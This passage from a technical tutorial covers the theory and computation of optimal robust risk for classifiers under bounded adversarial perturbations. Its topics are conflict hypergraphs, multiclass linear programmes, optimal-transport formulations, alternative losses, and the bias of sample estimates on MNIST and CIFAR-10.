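The lemma in the main text lacks the minus sign, but the proof in the appendix has it. For means of −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 0.5, the best exponent is $-x$, compared with $-2x$ without an adversary. The boundary stays at 0, but the classifier should be less confident on both sides of it.

### Common mistakes and how to detect them

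The easiest mistake is to join examples that are at most $\varepsilon$ apart instead of $2\varepsilon$, as Dohmatob's formula would suggest. This stretches the risk curve to twice its width. For the eight points at a budget of 0.5, it gives 1/4 instead of 3/8. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and classes of equal size, the risk at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 must be exactly 1/2. If it is lower, the threshold or the pixel scale is wrong.

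Pixel values and budgets can end up on different scales, because image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, while papers usually state budgets for pixel values from 0 to 1. If the pixels are on the larger scale and the budget on the smaller one, all distances are 255 times too large and the risk is zero at every budget of interest. In the opposite case, the risk jumps to 1/2 almost as soon as the budget rises above zero. Many training programs also divide each colour channel by its standard deviation, which stretches distances by different amounts in different channels. Printing the largest distance helps catch scaling errors, since no $\ell_2$ distance on the scale from 0 to 1 can exceed 28 for MNIST or 55.4 for CIFAR-10. Converting the pixels to a signed or floating-point type before subtracting prevents errors such as 3 minus 5 giving 254 in unsigned 8-bit arithmetic.

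If the same image occurs in both classes, the two copies conflict at a budget of zero, so the risk curve starts above zero. A mislabelled image has a similar effect at small budgets, because it lies among images of its true class and conflicts with many of them. Changing one label changes the maximum matching by at most one pair, so $k$ wrong labels among $N$ examples change the risk by at most $k/N$. But a single wrong label can greatly lower the budget at which the risk rises above zero. The closest cross-class pairs are therefore worth checking before interpreting that budget.

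The calculation never compares examples of the same class, so duplicates within a class are harder to notice, and one has to search each class separately to find them. They give an image extra weight. For example, a second copy of the point 9 would lower the risk from 3/8 to 3/9.

Another mistake is to ignore that real images have discrete pixel values. If the adversary has to produce a valid 8-bit image, it can change each pixel value only in whole steps of 1/255 under $\ell_\infty$, as with the whole-number pixels earlier. A threshold of twice the full budget can give too high a risk, and the error shows as jumps in the computed risk at budgets that are not multiples of 1/255. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the adversary can round the midpoint of two images to the nearest valid image. Rounding moves the midpoint by at most half a step per pixel value, which is an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 0.055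 for MNIST and 0.109 for CIFAR-10. This matters little at budgets of 3 or more. Requiring pixel values to stay between 0 and 1 has no effect, because the midpoint of two valid images is within that range.

Discrete values also make exact ties common. Under $\ell_\infty$, many pairs are exactly $2\varepsilon$ apart when $\varepsilon$ is a multiple of 1/255, and these pairs should count as conflicts. A rounding error can remove these conflicts, so that the computed risk rises one step too late. Computing $\ell_\infty$ distances and thresholds in whole numbers from 0 to 255 avoids this problem.

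## Extending the calculation to more than two classes

With two classes, the lowest robust risk depends only on which pairs of examples the adversary can make identical. With more classes, the adversary may also be able to move examples from three or more classes to the same point, and a list of conflicting pairs does not show whether it can.

Suppose three equally likely classes have one example each, at the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane, and the adversary's budget is measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. The adversary can make two examples identical by moving both to their midpoint, which requires a budget of at least half the side length. It can make all three identical by moving them to the centre of the triangle, which requires a budget of at least the side length divided by $\sqrt3$.

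| Side | Corner to midpoint | Corner to centre | Examples that can meet | Lowest deterministic risk | Lowest randomised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.9\varepsilon$ | $0.95\varepsilon$ | $1.10\varepsilon$ | Any two | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| $1.7\varepsilon$ | $0.85\varepsilon$ | $0.98\varepsilon$ | All three | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Every pair of corners conflicts at both side lengths, so a deterministic classifier can be robustly correct on only one corner, and its risk is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier gives each input a probability for every label and draws a label accordingly. Its loss is the probability of drawing a wrong label. The adversary knows these probabilities but must move the input before the draw.

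At a side of $1.9\varepsilon$, the randomised classifier can give probability 1/2 to each of the two classes wherever two balls overlap, and probability 1 to the only possible class elsewhere in the balls. Each example then gets its correct label with probability at least 1/2, wherever the adversary moves it. To see that no classifier does better on average, let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the lowest probabilities of the correct label that the adversary can force for the three examples. The adversary can move any two examples to the same point, so any two of these probabilities add up to at most 1. Adding the three inequalities gives $q_1+q_2+q_3\le\tfrac32$, so the average is at most 1/2.

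When the triangle's side is $1.7\varepsilon$, an adversary can move all three examples to the centre. The probabilities of the three labels add up to 1 there, so the average probability of the correct label is at most 1/3. A classifier that always gives the same label achieves this bound.

The longest distance in a group also doesn't determine whether all its points can meet. In a triangle with sides $1.2\varepsilon$, $1.2\varepsilon$ and $1.9\varepsilon$, the midpoint of the longest side is within $0.95\varepsilon$ of all three corners, so all three can meet there. From here on, the optimal robust risk $R^*$ for more than two classes is the lowest risk over all classifiers, including randomised ones.

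### The conflict hypergraph and its linear programme

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) replaces the conflict graph with a conflict hypergraph. Its vertices are the examples. A hyperedge is any set of examples, each from a different class, that the adversary can move to the same point, so it cannot have more members than there are classes. A single example also counts as a hyperedge.

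Let $p_v$ be the probability of example $v$, and define $q_v$ as for the triangle. Then

$$1-R^*_\varepsilon = \max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{v\in e} q_v\le 1 \text{ for every hyperedge } e,\quad q_v\ge 0.$$

Every classifier satisfies the constraints, because the label probabilities at the common point of a hyperedge add up to 1. Conversely, for any numbers $q_v$ that satisfy the constraints, some classifier gives every example its correct label with probability at least $q_v$. At any point $x'$, this classifier assigns each class the largest $q_v$ among its examples that the adversary can move to $x'$, or 0 if there are none. The adversary can move the examples with these largest values to $x'$, so they form a hyperedge and their values add up to at most 1. Any leftover probability can go to an arbitrary class.

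The dual programme describes the attack. It gives each hyperedge a weight $z_e\ge0$ and minimises the total weight, subject to the hyperedges containing each example having a combined weight of at least $p_v$. The adversary picks a common point for each hyperedge and splits the mass of each example among the common points of its hyperedges. In the larger triangle, each pair has weight 1/6, so the adversary moves each example to each of its two midpoints half the time. The total weight is 1/2, which is the best possible accuracy. In the smaller triangle, a single hyperedge of weight 1/3 covers all three examples.

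When the three classes have different probabilities, the lowest risk without a common point for all three is $1-\max(p_1,p_2,p_3,\tfrac12)$. With a common point, it is $1-\max(p_1,p_2,p_3)$. For probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, these are 0.5 and 0.6. If one class has a probability of at least 1/2, the common point makes no difference, since always predicting that class is optimal in both cases. (Dai and colleagues print the two maxima as losses, but they are the probabilities of a correct answer.)

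### When randomising lowers the risk

For two classes, a randomised classifier never has a lower robust risk than every deterministic classifier. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier gives label 1 to $x$. Draw one number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and give label 1 to all inputs with $f(x)>U$ and label 0 to the rest. Each value of $U$ defines a deterministic classifier. If $m$ is the lowest value of $f$ in the ball around a class 1 example, the adversary can cause an error there when $U$ is above $m$. This has probability $1-m$, which is the loss of the randomised classifier on that example. The same argument works for class 0, using the highest value of $f$ in the ball. The average robust risk of the deterministic classifiers therefore equals the robust risk of the randomised one, and at least one of them does no worse than the average.

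This argument needs a single number that orders the inputs from one label to the other, and with three classes there is none. The triangle is the simplest case in which randomising helps, but the advantage does not depend on three balls that overlap only in pairs. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm that arrangement is impossible. The balls are boxes, and if their intervals overlap pairwise in every coordinate, each coordinate has a value common to all of them. Yet randomising can still help, as these five equally likely points with a budget of 1 show:

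| Class | Points |
|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) and (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 0) and (3, 2) |
| C | (1, 3) |

The conflicts form a ring, from (0, 2) to (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 2), (1, 3) and back to (0, 2). A deterministic classifier can be robustly correct on at most two of these points, so its risk is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can label each point correctly with probability 1/2 under any allowed perturbation, so its risk is 1/2.

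Dai and colleagues also tested three classes with normal distributions in the plane, whose means lay 3 units from the origin in three symmetric directions. They compared the optimum for 1,000 samples per class with the better of two deterministic rules, one that divides the plane into three sectors and one that gives every point the same label. For a variance of 0.05, the better rule matched the optimum up to a budget of about 2.5. The means are 5.2 units apart, so any two of them can meet once the budget reaches 2.6, but all three can meet only once it reaches 3. Randomising is useful for budgets between 2.6 and 3.

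The advantage of randomizing also depends on what the adversary knows. If the classifier picks one deterministic rule at random in advance and the adversary learns which one, the risk is an average of the deterministic rules' risks, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

Deterministic classifiers are also harder to optimise. The examples on which such a classifier is robustly correct form a set without conflicts, and finding the heaviest such set is NP-hard in general graphs, so no fast algorithm is known. Dai and colleagues instead bound its weight with a random procedure. It draws examples repeatedly, with chances proportional to chosen weights $w_v$, and keeps each example that comes up before any example that conflicts with it. Some deterministic classifier therefore has an accuracy of at least

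$$\sum_v p_v\,\frac{w_v}{w_v+\sum_{u\sim v}w_u},$$

where $u\sim v$ means that $u$ and $v$ conflict. With equal weights, this gives 1/3 for the ring of five, compared with the true value of 2/5.

### Using only small groups

For ten classes with 5,000 examples each, there are about $10^{37}$ sets that might be hyperedges. One can build up the list from pairs, because a group can meet only if all its subgroups can. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the test is whether the smallest ball containing the group has a radius of at most $\varepsilon$. If the centre of the sphere through all the points lies within their convex hull, this radius is

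$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,\mathbf 1^\top D^{-1}\mathbf 1}},$$

where $D$ is the matrix of squared distances and $\mathbf 1$ a vector of ones. Otherwise a smaller set of points determines the ball, as the longest side does in an obtuse triangle.

Even so, there are often too many hyperedges to list. A common shortcut is to keep only those with at most $L$ members. Removing constraints cannot lower the programme's maximum, so the resulting risk is still a lower bound on the optimal risk. This bound is the exact optimal risk in a game that is easier for the classifier, because the adversary must also give it a list of $L$ labels that includes the true one.

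How much this loses depends on the data. Suppose ten equally likely classes have one example each, all at the same distance $s$ from one another, which requires at least nine dimensions. An adversary can move $m$ of the examples to the same point once its budget reaches $s\sqrt{(m-1)/(2m)}$. Wherever $m$ balls overlap, the best classifier then gives each of those $m$ classes a probability of $1/m$.

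| Budget as a multiple of $s$, from | Size of the groups that can meet | Lowest robust risk | Bound from pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.577 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.612 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 0.671 | 10 | 9/10 | 1/2 |

The bound from groups of at most $L$ cannot exceed $1-1/L$, because $q_v=1/L$ satisfies the remaining constraints. A deterministic classifier has a risk of 9/10 in every row.

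García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, bound the loss from truncation by what the best attack does. If that attack gives groups of size $k$ a total weight of $\Lambda_k$, the truncated value falls short by at most

$$\sum_{k>L}\Big(\frac kL-1\Big)\Lambda_k.$$

We can see why by replacing each group of $k > L$ members with all its subgroups of size $L$, weighted equally. Covering all $k$ members then takes $k/L$ times the original weight. When all ten equidistant examples meet, the attack uses one group of weight 1/10, and for $L=2$ the bound is $(5-1)/10=0.4$, which equals the gap between 9/10 and 1/2.

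One needs the best attack to evaluate this bound, but the solution for pairs alone also limits the error. With pairs only, some optimal solution uses just the values 0, 1/2 and 1. Let $H$ be the total probability of the examples with value 1/2, and $K$ the number of classes. Examples with value 1 conflict only with examples with value 0. A deterministic classifier can therefore be correct on all examples with value 1, and on those with value 1/2 that belong to one class. The best choice of class adds at least $H/K$ to its accuracy, where the programme for pairs counts $H/2$. If $R^{(2)}$ is the risk from pairs alone,

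$$R^{(2)}\ \le\ R^*\ \le\ R^{(2)}+\Big(\frac12-\frac1K\Big)H\ \le\ \Big(2-\frac2K\Big)R^{(2)}.$$

The last step holds because the examples with value 1/2 contribute $H/2$ to $R^{(2)}$. The upper limits also apply to the best deterministic classifier. Pairs alone therefore determine the risk to within a factor of 4/3 with three classes and 1.8 with ten. With two classes the factor is 1, which again proves that randomising does not help in that case. If no example has the value 1/2, larger groups and randomisation make no difference for any number of classes.

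### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues solved the full programme for the digits 1, 4 and 7 of MNIST with an $\ell_2$ adversary. On all the training images of these digits, the lowest robust risk was 0.0045 at a budget of 2, 0.026 at 2.5, 0.110 at 3 and 0.259 at 3.5. Leaving out the groups of three made a visible difference only when the risk exceeded about 0.4.

They could not solve the full programme for all ten classes, so they computed several bounds instead. These are the running times for the CIFAR-10 training set at a budget of 4, on ten processors.

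| Method | What it gives | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | Lower bound | 188 |
| Groups of up to three | Lower bound | 10,414 |
| Groups of up to four | Lower bound | More than 86,400 |
| Separate two-class problems, combined | Lower bound | 328 |
| Random procedure for deterministic classifiers | Upper bound | 192 |

At small budgets, larger groups had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, there were about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, and none of them changed the lower bound. At a budget of 4, larger groups outnumbered pairs by about 100 to 1 but still had no noticeable effect. Dai and colleagues found that few examples with a probability near 1/2 belonged to triangles of conflicts that could all meet at one point. A triple whose values are 1, 0 and 0, for example, already satisfies the extra constraint.

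They conclude that pairs of classes are enough in practice. At moderate budgets the upper bound supports this, because it nearly coincides with the lower bounds and the true risk lies between them. The upper bound rises sharply from a budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Beyond these budgets the evidence is much weaker, and a bound from pairs can never exceed 1/2.

Combining two-class problems gave a much looser bound. This method computes the lowest risk for each pair of classes and then finds the mixture of pairs that is worst for the classifier. In the corresponding game, the adversary must choose the rival class before it sees the example. Suppose there are three classes with two examples each, and the six examples form three separate conflicting pairs, one for each pair of classes. The true risk is 1/2, because the classifier must get one example in each conflicting pair wrong.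 But any two classes contain four examples and only one conflict, so every two-class risk is 1/4, and the combined bound is also 1/4.

The two-class results show which pairs of classes are hardest to separate. On MNIST at a budget of 3, the minimum risk was much higher for 4 and 9 and for 7 and 9 than for any other pair. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, it was highest for birds and deer. An MNIST image of a 1 is on average 4.33 away from the nearest image of another digit, and an image of a 0 is 7.07 away. The class averages for CIFAR-10 are larger, from 8.22 to 10.91, which fits the fact that its risk starts to rise at a larger budget.

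The lowest ten-class risk on MNIST at a budget of 2 can only be approximately 0, though Dai and colleagues describe it as 0. The digits 1, 4 and 7 make up about 31% of the training set and have a three-class risk of 0.0045, so any ten-class classifier has a risk of at least 0.0014.

### The transport problem with many classes

The dual programme is a transport problem for finite data. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, prove the equivalence for general distributions. Let $\mu_i$ be the distribution of class $i$ multiplied by its prior. For an adversary with a fixed budget, their result is

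$$1-R^*_\varepsilon = \min\Big\{\lambda(\mathcal X):\ W_\infty(\mu_i,\mu_i')\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \mu_i'\le\lambda\ \text{ for every class } i\Big\}.$$

The adversary moves each $\mu_i$ to $\mu_i'$, and $\lambda$ is the smallest measure that is at least as large as every $\mu_i'$. At each point, $\lambda$ equals the mass of the most common class there, which is the mass the best classifier gets right. The adversary therefore makes the classes overlap to minimize the total mass of $\lambda$. With two equally likely classes, this total is $\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_0',P_1'))$, which gives the earlier formula when the adversary chooses its best pair of distributions.

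García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalised barycentre problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycentre is a kind of average of several distributions that minimises the total cost of transporting them to it. Here the classes can have different masses, and each needs to match only part of $\lambda$. In the larger triangle, $\lambda$ has mass 1/6 at each of the three midpoints. In the smaller one, it has mass 1/3 at the centre.

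To turn this into a transport problem, split $\lambda$ according to which classes meet at each place. For every group $A$ of classes, let $\gamma_A$ be a joint measure on tuples with one example from each class in $A$, using only tuples that the adversary can move to a common point. The adversary minimises the total mass

$$\sum_A \gamma_A(\mathcal X^A),$$

while the parts of each class used in the different groups must add up to $\mu_i$. This is multimarginal optimal transport, which couples several distributions at once instead of two. For finite data, the masses of the tuples are the hyperedge weights $z_e$.

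The usual multimarginal problem couples a fixed number of distributions with equal masses. García Trillos and colleagues obtain this form by adding an artificial point to the data to represent an empty place in a tuple. The cost of a tuple is then the best accuracy a classifier can achieve when the adversary optimally attacks only the examples in that tuple. With $K$ classes, the adversary can therefore solve the problem for sets of at most $K$ examples and then choose how to group the data.

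Forming the largest possible groups is not always the adversary's best choice. Suppose there are six equally likely examples. The adversary can move three of them, one from each of three classes, to a common point, and each of these three also conflicts with its own partner, which conflicts with nothing else. If the adversary merges the three, their partners stay separate and the best classifier is correct on four of the six examples. If the adversary instead moves each of the three to meet its partner, the best classifier is correct on only three.

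The solution of the dual problem also gives an optimal classifier, through the same construction as for the hypergraph. The originally published formula could produce negative probabilities, which a later version replaces with 0. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) uses the transport formulation to prove limit theorems for the multiclass risk.

García Trillos and colleagues warned in 2022 that general-purpose multimarginal solvers may become too slow beyond four classes. The two algorithms in García Trillos and colleagues' 2024 paper therefore use only groups of examples that can meet, and they limit the size of those groups. One solves the resulting linear programme. The other, a version of Sinkhorn's algorithm, adds an entropy term that favours spreading mass over many groups, then repeatedly rescales the group weights, one class at a time, until they match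 the masses of the examples.

The entropy term makes the problem smoother but moves the solution away from the optimum. Dai and colleagues note that the computed values approach the exact risk only as this term shrinks. However, any weights that exactly match the masses describe a possible attack, so they still give a valid lower bound on the risk.

### Other loss functions

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory to convex losses, including cross-entropy and squared error. For a fixed budget and a finite data set, the lowest cross-entropy loss $L^*_\varepsilon$ is the minimum of $-\sum_v p_v\ln q_v$, as with two classes, but under the hyperedge constraints. In the larger triangle, the solution is again $q_v=\tfrac12$, with a loss of $\ln2=0.69$. In the smaller triangle,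 it is $q_v=\tfrac13$, with a loss of $\ln3=1.10$.

A family of losses connects this problem to the 0-1 one:

$$\ell_\alpha(q)=\frac{1-q^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the 0-1 loss $1-q$, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes cross-entropy. Suppose that three examples, one each from classes A, B and C, are equally likely, and that the example from A conflicts with the other two, which do not conflict with each other.

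| $\alpha$ | Probability for the example of A | Probability for each of the others | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0-1 loss) | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.509 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.637 |

García Trillos and García Trillos state that for any $\alpha$ below 1 an optimal classifier can assign probability 0 to a class. With a fixed budget and finite data, it cannot assign probability 0 to an example's correct label unless $\alpha$ is 0. For positive $\alpha$, the slope of $\ell_\alpha$ is infinite at 0, so raising that probability slightly above 0 would lower the loss on the example by more than it raises the loss elsewhere.

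The lowest loss never falls as $\alpha$ grows, so the 0-1 optimum is already a lower bound for cross-entropy. One can improve it without solving another problem. The average of $-\ln q_v$ is at least $-\ln$ of the average $q_v$, and this average is at most $1-R^*$, so

$$L^*_\varepsilon\ge-\ln(1-R^*_\varepsilon).$$

For the three examples, this raises the bound from 0.333 to 0.405, still well below the exact value of 0.637. In both triangles, the new bound equals the exact value because all examples have the same probability.

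The barycentre problem has a counterpart for cross-entropy, which replaces the requirement that $\lambda$ cover every class with a Kullback–Leibler penalty. For a given attack, the best $\lambda$ is the sum of the moved classes. Substituting this $\lambda$ shows that $L^*_\varepsilon$ is the largest conditional entropy of the label given the moved input, so the adversary tries to leave as much uncertainty about the label as possible.

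The first experiment used 20 points from each of three normal distributions in the plane. The lowest loss rose with both the budget and $\alpha$, up to the loss of a classifier that assigns each class a probability of 1/3. At a budget of 1, the optimal classifiers for the 0-1 and cross-entropy losses differed by more than 0.1 only at points near the class boundaries.

The second experiment used 50 MNIST images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with groups of at most two or three examples. Allowing groups of three gave higher bounds, but made little difference at small budgets. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the curves rose in steps, and at large budgets the solver failed to converge for cross-entropy. In such cases, the result for $\alpha=0.75$ is still a valid lower bound, at least as high as the 0-1 bound. Starting the solver from the solution for a smaller $\alpha$ made it much faster.

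Part of this extension already existed for finite data and a fixed budget. Dai and colleagues had noted that their constraints apply to every loss that decreases with the probability of the correct label, and Bhagoji and colleagues had solved the cross-entropy problem for two classes. García Trillos and García Trillos add general distributions, adversaries that are penalized for each move instead of having a fixed budget, and losses such as squared error that depend on the probabilities of all the labels. Their MNIST experiment used only 200 images, so it does not show how well the method works on a full data set.

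## Estimating the risk of the population from a sample

A deployed classifier has to classify new images, so the lowest robust risk on the population matters more than the lowest robust risk on a sample. On average, the sample value underestimates the population value.

### Why the sample optimum is too low

Let $\hat R_\varepsilon(h)$ be the robust risk of a classifier $h$ on $n$ independent examples, and let $\hat R^*_\varepsilon$ be its minimum over all classifiers, which the matching algorithm computes. For a classifier fixed in advance, $\hat R_\varepsilon(h)$ averages out to the population risk $R_\varepsilon(h)$ over many samples. The minimum, however, picks whichever classifier happens to suit the sample at hand. Hence

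$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_h \hat R_\varepsilon(h)\Big]\ \le\ \min_h \mathbb E\big[\hat R_\varepsilon(h)\big]\ =\ R^*_\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the inputs in both classes are fair coin tosses, and heads and tails are too far apart for the adversary to confuse. The classes have the same distribution, so the lowest risk is 1/2. Take $m$ examples of each class, with $a$ heads in one class and $b$ in the other. The matching pairs heads with heads and tails with tails, which leaves $|a-b|$ examples of each class unmatched. The lowest risk on the sample is therefore $(m-|a-b|)/(2m)$.

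| Examples per class | Average sample optimum | Population optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.412 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.472 | 0.5 |

With one coin, the bias soon becomes small. If each input instead consists of 30 coin tosses, there are about a billion possible inputs. A sample of 5,000 examples per class has 25 million cross-class pairs, and the expected number of identical pairs is only about 0.02. The sample optimum is therefore almost always 0, even though the population optimum is still 1/2.

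Distance has the same effect for continuous inputs. For two normal classes in 784 dimensions with identity covariance and means 5 apart, the lowest risk against an $\ell_2$ adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ is $Q(2.5-\varepsilon)$, which is 6.7% at a budget of 1 and reaches 1/2 at a budget of 2.5. But each coordinate adds about 2 to the squared distance between two sampled points, so points of different classes are typically $\sqrt{2\times784+25}\approx40$ apart. With 2,000 examples per class, the closest pair is around 35 apart. The lowest risk on the sample therefore stays at 0 up to a budget of about 17, even though no classifier does better than guessing on the population once the budget reaches 2.5.

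Harel and Mannor (2012), in *The Perturbed Variation*, proved a general result of this kind for the threshold transport cost. They draw both classes uniformly from the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, so that the true cost is 0 at every budget. Unless the sample size is exponential in $d$, the cost computed from the sample exceeds 0.5 with 99% probability, which puts the sample optimum below 1/4 instead of at 1/2. (Their printed limit on the sample size is $\tfrac14e^{d(1-t^2/2)/2}$ for a threshold $t=2\varepsilon$. It is too generous for thresholds close to 1, but the result holds if one squares the bracket.)

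More data reduces the bias. The average sample optimum never falls as the sample grows, which can be shown by leaving out each of $n+1$ examples in turn. The best classifier for the full sample has the same average error over these smaller samples as on the full one, and the best classifier for each smaller sample does at least as well on that sample.

If a share $p$ of all cross-class pairs conflict, $m$ examples per class produce about $m^2p$ conflicts. As long as conflicts are rare, nearly all of them enter the matching, so the sample optimum is about $mp/2$ and doubles when the sample size doubles. If the sample optimum is still growing at this rate, it is far from the population value.

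### A lower bound that holds in any dimension

Because the bias has a known direction, a positive sample optimum still proves something. If one replaces a single example, the maximum matching loses or gains at most one pair, so the sample optimum changes by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far such a stable quantity can rise above its average:

$$\Pr\big[\hat R^*_\varepsilon-\mathbb E\hat R^*_\varepsilon\ge t\big]\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

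Setting the right side to 0.05 gives $t=\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$. Since the average is at most $R^*_\varepsilon$, with 95% confidence

$$R^*_\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat R^*_\varepsilon-\sqrt{\frac{\ln20}{2n}}.$$

The deduction is about 0.019 for 4,000 examples and 0.012 for 10,000. It does not depend on the dimension, the norm or the shape of the classes. Harel and Mannor used the same stability argument and concluded that only the bias, not the random variation around the average, can depend exponentially on the dimension.

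The bound also holds for more than two classes. Dai and colleagues report a value of 0.110 for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, based on roughly 18,800 training images. The deduction is 0.009, so the population risk is at least 0.101 with 95% confidence. This assumes the images are independent draws, which is doubtful for digits written by the same person.

A sharper lower bound is available for small risks with two classes. If all examples are drawn independently from the whole population, the number of errors that a population-optimal classifier $h^*$ makes on the sample follows a binomial distribution with error probability $R^*_\varepsilon$. The sample optimum is never higher than the error rate of $h^*$ on the sample, so any lower confidence limit for a binomial probability remains valid when computed from the sample optimum. For example, if the matching among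 4,000 examples has 40 pairs, the sample optimum is 0.01. The general formula then gives a negative lower bound, while the binomial limit is about 0.0075.

Both versions apply to a single budget chosen in advance. To cover 20 budgets at once, one can replace $\ln20$ with $\ln400$, which raises the deduction for 4,000 examples from 0.019 to 0.027.

If the sample optimum is 0, the formula gives a negative lower bound and the binomial limit is 0. No statistic can give a positive lower bound from such a sample without assumptions about the population, since well-separated classes and the identical classes with 30 coin tosses can both produce samples without conflicts. Pydi and Jog computed a sample optimum of 0 for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. They add that the optimum for the true distributions may well be positive, because they think it unreasonable to expect a classifier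 to be perfectly robust against very strong attacks.

Harel and Mannor suggest correcting the bias with the bootstrap, which involves drawing new samples with replacement from the original one and measuring how the estimate changes. This can help when the original sample contains many conflicts. If it contains none, every bootstrap sample consists of copies of points that do not conflict, so the estimate remains 0.

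### How fast the sample optimum converges

At budget zero, the sample optimum need not converge to the Bayes risk. If both classes have densities, two sampled points almost never coincide, so the sample optimum is 0 whatever the Bayes risk is. A positive budget makes convergence possible but does not guarantee it.

Harel and Mannor state a guarantee for the $\ell_\infty$ norm that requires no condition on the class distributions. The error is of order $\sqrt{\mathcal N/n}$, where $\mathcal N$ is the number of boxes with sides as long as the threshold needed to cover the data. In $d$ dimensions, $\mathcal N$ grows like $(1/2\varepsilon)^d$. For 784 pixels and a threshold of 1/2, it is $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$.

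Even this weak guarantee does not hold in general. In the plane with the $\ell_2$ norm, let class 0 be uniform on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and class 1 uniform on the segment from $(0, 2\varepsilon)$ to $(1, 2\varepsilon)$. The adversary can move both classes onto the line halfway between them, so the lowest risk is 1/2. But in a sample of any size, with probability 1, no point of class 1 lies exactly above a point of class 0, so all cross-class distances exceed $2\varepsilon$ and the sample optimum is 0. The same failure occurs in the $\ell_\infty$ norm with diagonal segments, for example one from (0, 0) to (1, −1) and a copy of it shifted by $(2\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon)$.

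The difficulty here is that the population risk jumps from 0 to 1/2 at exactly this budget. A convergence theorem has to exclude such jumps. Jog (2020), in *Reverse Euclidean and Gaussian isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets with applications*, does so by assuming that each class is a distribution with bounded support to which somebody has added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. In at least three dimensions, the sample value of $D_\varepsilon$ is then within $a$ of the true value with probability $1-\delta$ if the number of examples per class is of order

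$$\frac{K^d\,\log(1/\delta)}{a^{2d}},$$

where $K$ grows as $\sigma$ or the budget shrinks, and can itself be exponential in $d$.

The proof compares three budgets. Couple each class with its own sample, and the two samples with each other. By the inequality for chained couplings,

$$D_{\varepsilon+2\eta}(P_0,P_1)\le D_\varepsilon(\hat P_0,\hat P_1)+D_\eta(P_0,\hat P_0)+D_\eta(P_1,\hat P_1),$$

where $\hat P_0$ and $\hat P_1$ are the samples and $\eta$ is a small extra budget. Markov's inequality bounds each of the last two terms by $W_1/(2\eta)$, and the $W_1$ distance between a distribution and its sample shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. A similar chain gives an inequality in the other direction.

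The remaining step is to show that a small change in the budget changes $D$ only slightly. By Strassen's formula, the change in $D$ depends on how much class mass lies in a thin layer around an enlarged set. Jog proves that enlarging a set smooths its boundary enough to limit this mass, and that the limit rises as the budget falls. The error is then of order $W_1/\eta+K\eta$. The best choice of $\eta$ makes it proportional to $\sqrt{KW_1}$, and hence to $n^{-1/(2d)}$. Halving the error takes $4^d$ times as many examples, or about a million times as many in ten dimensions.

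These rates are worst-case guarantees, and convergence may be faster on real images. Harel and Mannor expect faster convergence when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. Jog leaves open whether $K$ must grow exponentially with the dimension.

### Limit theorems and the jump in the optimal risk

Kim and Kwon give a three-class example in which the optimal risk jumps. The adversary has an $\ell_1$ budget of 1, and three equally likely classes are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The adversary can move all three to the origin, so the optimal risk is 2/3. If the last class is instead at $(-1-\tfrac1k, 0)$, it is more than 2 away from both others. The adversary can then confuse only those two with each other, and the optimal risk is 1/3. The risk stays at 1/3 for every $k$, even as the class approaches (−1, 0), and jumps to 2/3 only in the limit.

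The optimal classifiers do not converge either. For every $k$, the optimal classifier must give the shifted class probability 0 at the origin, but in the limit it must give each class probability 1/3 there. Sampling alone would not cause this jump, because every sampled point lies exactly at one of the three positions. The example with parallel segments shows that the same kind of jump can make an estimate from random samples fail.

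Kim and Kwon also show that the optimal risk is upper semicontinuous, which means that it can jump up in the limit but not down. As a sample grows, its optimal risk can therefore stay below the population value, as with the segments, but cannot converge to a value above it.

The limit theorems apply to an adversary that faces a penalty instead of a hard budget. The penalty for moving an example by a distance $\delta$ is, for example, $(\delta/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$, and the adversary maximises the error minus the average penalty. The theorems allow other penalties, provided they are strictly convex and eventually grow faster than the distance. Suppose two equally likely classes lie at 0 and 1.8 and $\varepsilon$ is 1. With a hard budget, the adversary moves both to 0.9 and the risk is 1/2. With $p=2$, the penalty for this move is 0.81, which exceeds the error it causes, so the adversary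 doesn't move the points and the value is 0. With $p=10$, the penalty is only 0.35, so the adversary moves them and the value is 0.15.

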